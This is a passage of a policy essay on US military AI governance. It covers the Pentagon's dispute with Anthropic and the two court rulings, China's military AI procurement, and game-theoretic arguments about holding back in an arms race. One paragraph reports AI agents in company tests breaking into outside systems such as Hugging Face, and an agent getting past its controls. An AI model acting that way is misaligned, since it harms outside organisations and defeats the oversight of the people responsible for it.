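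GAO has also criticised the Pentagon's testing policies, mainly for involving testers too late. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that auditors compared the policies with the methods of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies test early, repeat the tests as the design changes and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, a call for the Navy to require continuing input from users. The Navy replied that its policy already covered this. None of the recommendations was specific to AI, but early and repeated tests suit software that changes every few weeks.

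In April 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about which tests to write into a contract. Without that requirement, teams may not learn from earlier failed tests.

### Confidence or restraint

Defenders of these rules usually present them as helping the military use AI, not as slowing it down. The 2022 plan argues that trust speeds up adoption by overcoming hesitation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". A commander who knows when a system fails can use it with more confidence than one who has only seen a demonstration. GAO similarly warned that the missing staff and charter could slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov. Even the CDAO's Responsible AI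 Division has the job of accelerating adoption, partly by removing regulatory barriers.

This is a good argument for testing, but it makes the rules poor evidence that the Pentagon would stop. A safety office whose purpose is to get systems into use will count a safe system in service as a success. It might hold back a bad one, but nothing in its task would lead it to recommend leaving a useful weapon unbuilt.

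Critics doubt that the rules do even the narrower job. In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, all Democrats, expressed "growing concern" that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of effective governance. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had complained in May 2025 that the Pentagon often doesn't make clear who is responsible for what. If three people oversee responsible AI for the whole department and the requirements don't mention responsible AI, a programme manager in a hurry can ignore the tenets at little risk.

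The critics are more persuasive about the tenets. Directive 3000.09 is harder to judge because it gives named officials the power to refuse a weapon before formal development begins. But there is no public case of them doing so, or of the Pentagon stopping an AI programme for breaking its ethical principles or the tenets.

That could mean the reviewers approve whatever reaches them. It could also mean that few weapons reach them, because developers keep an operator in charge of choosing targets to qualify for the exemption. In that case the directive would be changing designs without producing a refusal. Officials might also settle their objections privately, or refuse weapons that remain secret. The annual reports that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2025 act should help the defence committees judge which explanation is right. If the Pentagon published even just the number of weapons it had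 reviewed and approved, outsiders could begin to judge as well.

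## What happened when AI companies refused or paused

No Pentagon official has publicly refused an AI weapon, but two of the Pentagon's suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, have refused work. Each refusal is a rough natural experiment. A programme that depends on one company should stop or at least slow down when that company holds back, unless someone else can do the work. In both cases, someone else was able to do it.

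### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping Project Maven to recognise objects in drone video. That spring thousands of its employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen people resigned. In June managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

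The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Maven, because Palantir took over. The change of supplier may have delayed the project, though it is hard to say by how much. Replacing Google was probably easy, because in 2018 many firms could train software to find a lorry in a photograph, and Maven did not yet need a model that only a handful of companies could build.

Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven years. The company removed it from its principles in February 2025, and its executives wrote about a global competition for AI leadership, much as officials do when they reject a pause. That July, Google signed one of the Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies. Its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil.

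In March 2026 a group of Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies continued to supply the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

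The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth extended that demand to all new AI contracts in his January strategy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

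Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare and surveillance for different reasons. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not limit much. A better model could remove the first objection but would make the surveillance problem worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

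The exceptions would have stopped little of what the military was doing with AI. Claude was already part of Maven, which these terms allowed because a person approves each strike. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the exceptions, because it could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The dispute was therefore about a contractual promise.

### The case for each side

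The Pentagon's main argument is that officials should decide how the military uses AI, because they answer to the President and the public, while a company answers to its owners. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same argument in a statement from the institute, saying that a company "cannot reasonably expect" to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier added its own exceptions, a commander would have to remember which missions each supplier allowed its software to be used for.

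Emil Michael gave the California court a more practical example. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception. Commanders would not want to make such a call during an attack. But this is an objection to granting exceptions by phone, and it would not apply to a fixed limit that everyone knew in advance.

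According to Huamani (2026), government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, the Pentagon has to trust the company that made the model.

Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could safely do. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. This argument about safety is a good defence of the exception for autonomous weapons, because the developer knows a lot about where its model fails, but it works less well for surveillance. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose and values, so the Pentagon had some reason to see them as more than a safety warning.

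### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, even though using the Act would imply that the military needed it.

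Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company, according to the March injunction of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). On 4 March, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," even though he had just described the company in a memo as an "unacceptable national security threat".

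### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. The courts disagreed on almost everything:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require malicious intent? | Yes | No |
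| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The government had also retreated from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military installed it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

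The appeals court had already shown more deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and Katsas found the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation sobering.

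According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms. Both look weaker in Lin's account. The agency that had trouble in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

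At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had worried more generally that AI is unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She was right, but the models that replaced Claude are equally black boxes. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind.

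Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act, like the older statute, requires malicious intent, which nobody had shown. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the act covers someone who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the last phrase also implies malice, while the majority read it as covering manipulation for any reason. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" during the hearing.

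Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination. They also warned that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban, MeriTalk reports. The government opposed a rehearing in November. The court rarely grants one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it is likely to do so here because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

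A win for Anthropic would not put its two exceptions into a Pentagon contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and nobody in either case disputes this. The courts have been deciding how far the government may go in punishing a company that refuses.

### Who replaced Claude, and how quickly

Before the dispute, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, reported that OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use on the evening of the day Trump cut Anthropic off. The Pentagon therefore had a nominal replacement within hours.

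OpenAI's agreement may have included safeguards too. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. If OpenAI did obtain some protections, the Pentagon can accept limits that it helps design.

Removing Claude took far longer than signing with OpenAI. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove it, a period that ended on 1 September. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post description of the model as "deeply embedded" in military systems. The Air Force backed away from the same deadline for its contractors. In mid-October, Steptoe reported that the Pentagon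 had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not using it for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of the interview. His answer left open the possibility of other uses, almost nine months after Trump's order. Michael also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two exceptions in the court record. He may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

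It is unclear which of the remaining suppliers took over Claude's work inside Maven, and no reliable public figure exists for what the change cost. Part of the cost comes from testing, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate every new model before anyone can use it in operations. Contractors also have to find out where they use Claude, including in tools they bought from other companies.

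The government has had the most trouble giving up Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced it in April, a month after the designation. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using it around the same time, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. So the Pentagon could replace a general-purpose chatbot fairly easily, but when Anthropic had a capability its competitors lacked, the government kept dealing with the company despite having banned it.

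Refusing was expensive for Anthropic but did not ruin it. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it nevertheless raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised that way. A firm with that many civilian customers can afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but Shield AI or Anduril hardly could.

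### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The refusals by Google and Anthropic each affected one customer, the Pentagon. In the second half of 2026, AI companies also began to hold back their own development, for reasons unrelated to Pentagon contracts.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its controls, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which the Associated Press said covered the training of its latest models. It also shelved the October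 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, Reuters reported.

None of these pauses targeted military work, and none is publicly known to have interrupted the Pentagon's access to models it already had. Use of GenAI.mil was still growing in September, after OpenAI's first pause. The pauses were also short or partial, and the companies did not all pause at once. When OpenAI paused, the Pentagon could still turn to Google and xAI.

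Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to proposing a pause that would affect the military. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose xAI also supplies the Pentagon, posted that "Dario is right". The only firm promise was to let evaluators in, and nobody committed to a date or a limit on training. The three steps concern how companies build models, regardless of who the customer is.

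The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation. According to the Associated Press, the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments are voluntary and have no legal force. A company could keep all of them whether it sells the Pentagon every model it makes or refuses to.

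### If every supplier stopped

The Pentagon has coped with the loss of one supplier because others were willing to sell. An industry-wide pause, which has never been tried, would take away those alternatives. The court record in the Anthropic case gives some idea of what effect such a pause would have.

A pause in training would stop improvements to the military's existing models but would not switch them off. Lin found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot alter it or turn it off. To provide a better model, the company has to train and deliver a new one.

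The Pentagon would lose the models it expected to get next. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models runs from their public release, so it never starts if a company shelves the release, as OpenAI did in September. Cyber operations would probably suffer first, because defenders with last year's model may face attackers with a newer one. If Chinese companies carried on, that gap would widen, and the American companies would come under more pressure to resume.

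The government could resist the pause. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one company when he had others to choose from, and he would have a stronger motive if he had no alternative. The act might get him a model that a company had already built. It would be much harder to force several thousand researchers to train a better one when they and their employers believe that doing so is unsafe, and no administration has tried.

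## What is known of China's military AI

American officials who say that China would not stop are both describing its current work and predicting how it would react to an American halt. The description is easy to support because the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its purchasing notices, and American researchers have collected thousands of them. The prediction is much harder to test, since the United States has never halted its own military AI work.

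### "Intelligentized" warfare and its dates

The PLA talks about modernisation in terms of three processes, which Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, explained to a congressional commission:

- *Mechanization* means acquiring modern ships, aircraft and vehicles.
- *Informatization* means linking them to networks such as satellite navigation.
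- *Intelligentization* means adding AI, big data and other new technologies across the whole force.

Since 2020 China has aimed to mechanise its forces, network them and equip them with AI, all at the same time. Chinese theorists think of a modern military as a system whose parts depend on one another. The PLA would therefore attack the satellites, communications links and supply lines that American forces depend on, without needing to sink every ship. It wants AI to find those weak points faster than staff officers could.

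China has set three target dates for modernising its military, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The PLA aims to speed up the combined development of mechanisation, informatisation and "intelligentisation" (the adoption of AI) by 2027, "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035, and become a "world-class" force by 2049. The Pentagon takes the 2027 goal to mean that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year.

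These are goals for the whole force, and none of the published versions requires a particular AI system. China has not released the main requirements behind the 2027 goal, and the PLA was still working out its doctrine for intelligentized warfare in 2024. The dates show that China is serious about military AI, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether it is on schedule.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

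The most detailed public evidence is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which military bodies describe what they want and invite companies to bid. The researchers found the AI-related requests with keyword searches and a language model, then reviewed a large subset themselves.

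The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, track ships and combine images from satellites and drones. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. Several units wanted to predict unrest or political tension from news and social media. Much of this resembles what the Pentagon does with Maven, but the PLA particularly emphasises countering American strengths at sea and in space.

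Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and her colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas without expecting much from each one.

A contract is firmer evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to deliver something. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 had won at least twice, and nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners reported no state ownership. But 11 of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

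The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. The total is roughly what the Pentagon requested for its Pace-Setting Projects for 2027 alone. This comparison understates China's effort because public notices leave out secret work and contracts that the PLA offers privately to chosen firms. The number of notices grew by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

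Neither study can show whether the products worked or any unit adopted them. The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, so small experiments are probably overrepresented. The definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and factory robots. The 9,000 requests would be hard for other researchers to check, because they are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

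### Chinese and American models

Since 2025 the PLA has also been asking for language models from commercial laboratories. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describe several requests:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's openly available model, and could carry out "intelligent attack".
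- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States restricts, for research using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but their data cannot show how many chips the PLA obtained. Many other notices require domestic technology.

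Some military researchers use American models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at PLA institutions had adapted Llama, Meta's openly available model, for military use. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported in July 2026 that researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have reportedly used American models on a larger scale through "distillation", training their own models on the American models' outputs.

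The PLA, like the Pentagon, gets its most capable models from civilian companies, so a pause by Chinese companies would limit it much as a pause by American companies would limit the Pentagon. An American pause might also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy. But those developers are highly skilled themselves, so copying probably does not account for all their progress.

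### Parades, exercises and use in the field

China displays its uncrewed weapons quite openly. Its military parade in September 2025 featured ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to accompany crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, but not how well its software finds targets or how it responds to jamming.

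Exercises provide somewhat better evidence. The Syrian state news agency SANA summarises findings from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026. In exercises that year, PLA forces used AI to recognise targets, distribute fire among weapons and support commanders' decisions, and they operated crewed and uncrewed systems together. China also displayed the Atlas drone swarm and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that can release swarms of smaller drones.

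This is more than outsiders could see in February 2024, when Stokes found little public information about AI systems in service with the PLA. He thought at the time that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. Its exercises are still scripted to some degree, and it has not fought a war in decades. China has no publicly known equivalent of the American use of Maven against Iran.

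### Obstacles in Chinese writing

Chinese defence experts have been fairly frank about the PLA's problems with military AI. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study. The experts doubted that the PLA could gather and manage enough useful data, test its systems properly or protect its networks.

The shortage of data has continued since that study. According to SANA's summary, the commission reports that Chinese researchers still see a lack of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to teaching uncrewed systems to recognise what they sense. American developers had years of drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan. China may learn from Russia's drones in Ukraine, but footage from Ukrainian fields may not help systems much in recognising ships near Taiwan.

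PLA leaders have also complained that their doctrine changes too slowly. The PLA issued one generation of doctrine in 1999 and began the next only in 2020. It has no good way of making small updates in between, while new AI models appear every few months.

The PLA distrusts its own officers' decisions, and Probasco and her colleagues see this as a particular reason for its interest in decision-support systems. But Stokes expects China's leaders to hesitate to use AI for strategic decisions, because they insist on tight political control, especially of nuclear weapons.

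Chips also remain a problem. The PLA's requests for restricted Nvidia hardware suggest that domestic chips do not meet all its needs, and the commission found in November that China still could not make the most advanced processors and memory. Beijing seems willing to accept some delay to become self-sufficient. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none of the chips had arrived because Beijing was steering companies away from them to support its own chip makers.

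American analysts also point to organisational problems. Stokes told the commission that the Strategic Support Force, created in 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for AI development. China dissolved the force two months after that testimony. The Department of Defense also describes corruption investigations at the top of China's military. The Pentagon's AI office has been through reorganisations too, so such turmoil slows a programme but does not necessarily stop it.

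### American estimates and the missile gap

Most of this evidence reaches the public through Americans who want their government to act on it. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on chip exports. The Pentagon describes China's "historic military buildup" to Congress, which it also asks for funding. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, and in several places the sources are careful about its limits.

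Claims about spending need the most checking. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, released while Congress was debating the $1.5 trillion defence request. The consultancy estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The United States still spends far more on its military overall, with $954 billion in 2025 against China's $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Trump's figure of more than $4 trillion for China is about 12 times the institute's estimate.

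None of those figures covers AI alone. CBS News cites a 2020 CSET estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate predates the current generation of language models.

The United States has badly overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 concluded that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually put the number at four, and the gap was in the United States' favour.

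In 1958, American analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet leadership chose to build far fewer. The United States continued its own build-up after the estimate was corrected in 1961, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Purchasing notices could lead to a similar overestimate today, because they show what PLA units want but give little evidence of what the units have.

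The United States has also underestimated a rival's weapons. In the mid-1960s, its forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. AI is harder to count than missiles because most of it is software, which satellites can't photograph. China's military AI could be much less advanced than Washington thinks, or it could include systems that nobody outside the country has seen.

### How Chinese analysts see the United States

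Chinese analysts describe American programmes much as Americans describe China's. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that the United States is speeding up its use of military AI to preserve its battlefield advantages. Qi, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that each side takes the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater effort. He doubts that either will concede first. Pentagon officials make the same argument against a pause, with the two countries' roles reversed.

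He also credits the United States with restraint, citing Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. He does not mention Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which set up a board that can waive Pentagon rules. A Chinese planner who read the memo might trust the directive less.

Qi is an academic writing for an international audience, so his views may differ from those inside the PLA. According to the Pentagon's report, PLA researchers want China's military strategy to respond to the 2022 US National Defense Strategy, and PLA units that play the enemy in exercises copy American equipment and tactics. The Pentagon then cites these preparations to Congress as a reason for the United States to make its own.

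### Would China carry on?

China would very probably continue developing military AI if the United States stopped alone. Its reasons include Taiwan, its doubts about its officers and its wish for a world-class force by 2049, and none of these would disappear if the American programme ended. The PLA also considers itself the weaker side, so an American halt would give it a chance to catch up.

How much China would catch up is less clear. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that China's openly available models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that such a lead means little because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If so, six months without a new model should also make little difference on the battlefield, which weakens the case against a short pause.

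The evidence is weakest on whether China would accept a limit on both countries. China's notices, parades and exercises all date from a period when the United States was building as fast as it could, so they cannot show what the PLA would do if the United States held back. Beijing might see a freeze at current levels as a way to preserve the American lead. A narrower limit might be easier to accept, but Stokes found China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons ambiguous enough to let it build them later.

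## Theory and experiments on holding back while a rival may not

Nobody has seen how China would respond to an American halt, so every prediction about it rests on a theory. Most official statements assume that a state competing for its security cannot safely hold back while a rival may not. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, and their work helps to show when that assumption holds.

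### The argument in four premises

Officials tend to give the argument in a sentence or two, but it needs four premises:

1. Military AI gives whoever has it a real advantage.
2. China will probably keep building whatever the United States does.
3. Being behind is worse for the United States than a race in which both sides build.
4. Neither side can check on the other well enough to make a promise worth relying on.

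If all of this is true, a government that follows its interests will keep building. But the premises are more plausible for some systems than for others. Targeting software, which American forces have used in a war, is more likely to give an advantage than a chatbot for Army recruiters. The argument also treats the United States as a single actor with a single interest, although Congress, the armed forces and their contractors often want different things.

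### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known account of the underlying problem. No higher authority can enforce states' promises to each other, so a state that cooperates alone may face disaster. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself also make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, so those countries had reason to fear it even if Britain meant them no harm.

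Jervis uses two games to explain the choice of whether to hold back. In the Stag Hunt, hunters will catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can run off after a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave should go for the rabbit, because otherwise he may get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation is stronger, because each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Distrust can prevent cooperation in both games, but reassurance is enough to secure it only in the Stag Hunt.

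A footnote in Jervis's article describes a 1903 British Army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo's author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis. John Sherman and Cameron Stanley left out the same possibility when they rejected a pause in AI.

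Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable their country was when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

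The United States also has a large margin of safety today, with a nuclear arsenal and no hostile neighbour. Falling six months behind in language models would not expose it to invasion. It could be much more dangerous to fall behind on a system that could disable an enemy's defences all at once, if anyone can build one. People who disagree about a pause often have different systems in mind.

### Does AI favour attack, and could a rival tell?

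The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attack. The second is whether striking first is an advantage once both sides have their forces.

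Cheap drones can favour either the defender or the attacker. They can destroy tanks that cost far more, and in Ukraine they have made it dangerous for either army to gather vehicles for an assault, which helps the defender. But they can also hit airfields far behind the front, which helps the attacker.

Timing is more worrying, because software like Maven can help an attacker strike many targets before the other side has much chance to move them. China's plans to attack American satellites and communications also favour speed. If each government thinks a fast first strike could blind the other, neither will want to wait in a crisis.

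Leaders have often misjudged the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914 most of them expected a short war that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. After that experience, Britain and France wrongly expected another stalemate in 1939. Governments arm according to what they believe, so officials convinced that AI favours the attacker will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

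If states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can protect themselves without alarming each other. They also get a warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for an attack, and they can agree to ban those weapons specifically. Fortifications are the clearest defensive example because they can't move into another country. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

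Some military AI is fairly easy to classify by this standard. A fixed system that shoots down incoming drones can defend a base but cannot occupy territory. Most military AI is harder to classify, because software that finds an invader's tanks can also find a defender's. Cyber tools are harder still, because a model that finds software flaws can help to patch or exploit them.

Jervis expected a state to get some warning, because a rival would need time to build offensive weapons and could seldom hide them. A software update takes much less time, and outsiders can't see it. AI for targeting and cyber operations is therefore close to the worst case in his theory, in which attacking has the advantage over defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The prospects for restraint in his theory depend on the type of military AI, and are better for air defences, maintenance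 software and other systems that don't threaten anyone's territory.

### Two games with numbers

The table gives made-up scores for the United States, and China's mirror them. The scores illustrate how much the outcome depends on the temptation to build while the other country holds back.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States builds** | 3 in the Stag Hunt, 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 |

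Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. In the Stag Hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is at least as good as building when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means that *p* must be at least 2/3. The United States can therefore justify holding back without being certain that China will, as long as it thinks China is at least twice as likely to hold back as to build.

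In the Prisoner's Dilemma, building is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. For halting to match that, *p* would have to be 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Reassurance therefore doesn't help in a single round, because the United States does better by building even if it is sure that China will stop.

Governments face each other for decades, though, so they can punish cheating later. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next round compared with the present one. A government that expects to lose office soon may have a low *d*. Suppose also that one side cheats by building in secret for *k* rounds before the other finds out, and that both then build in every later round.

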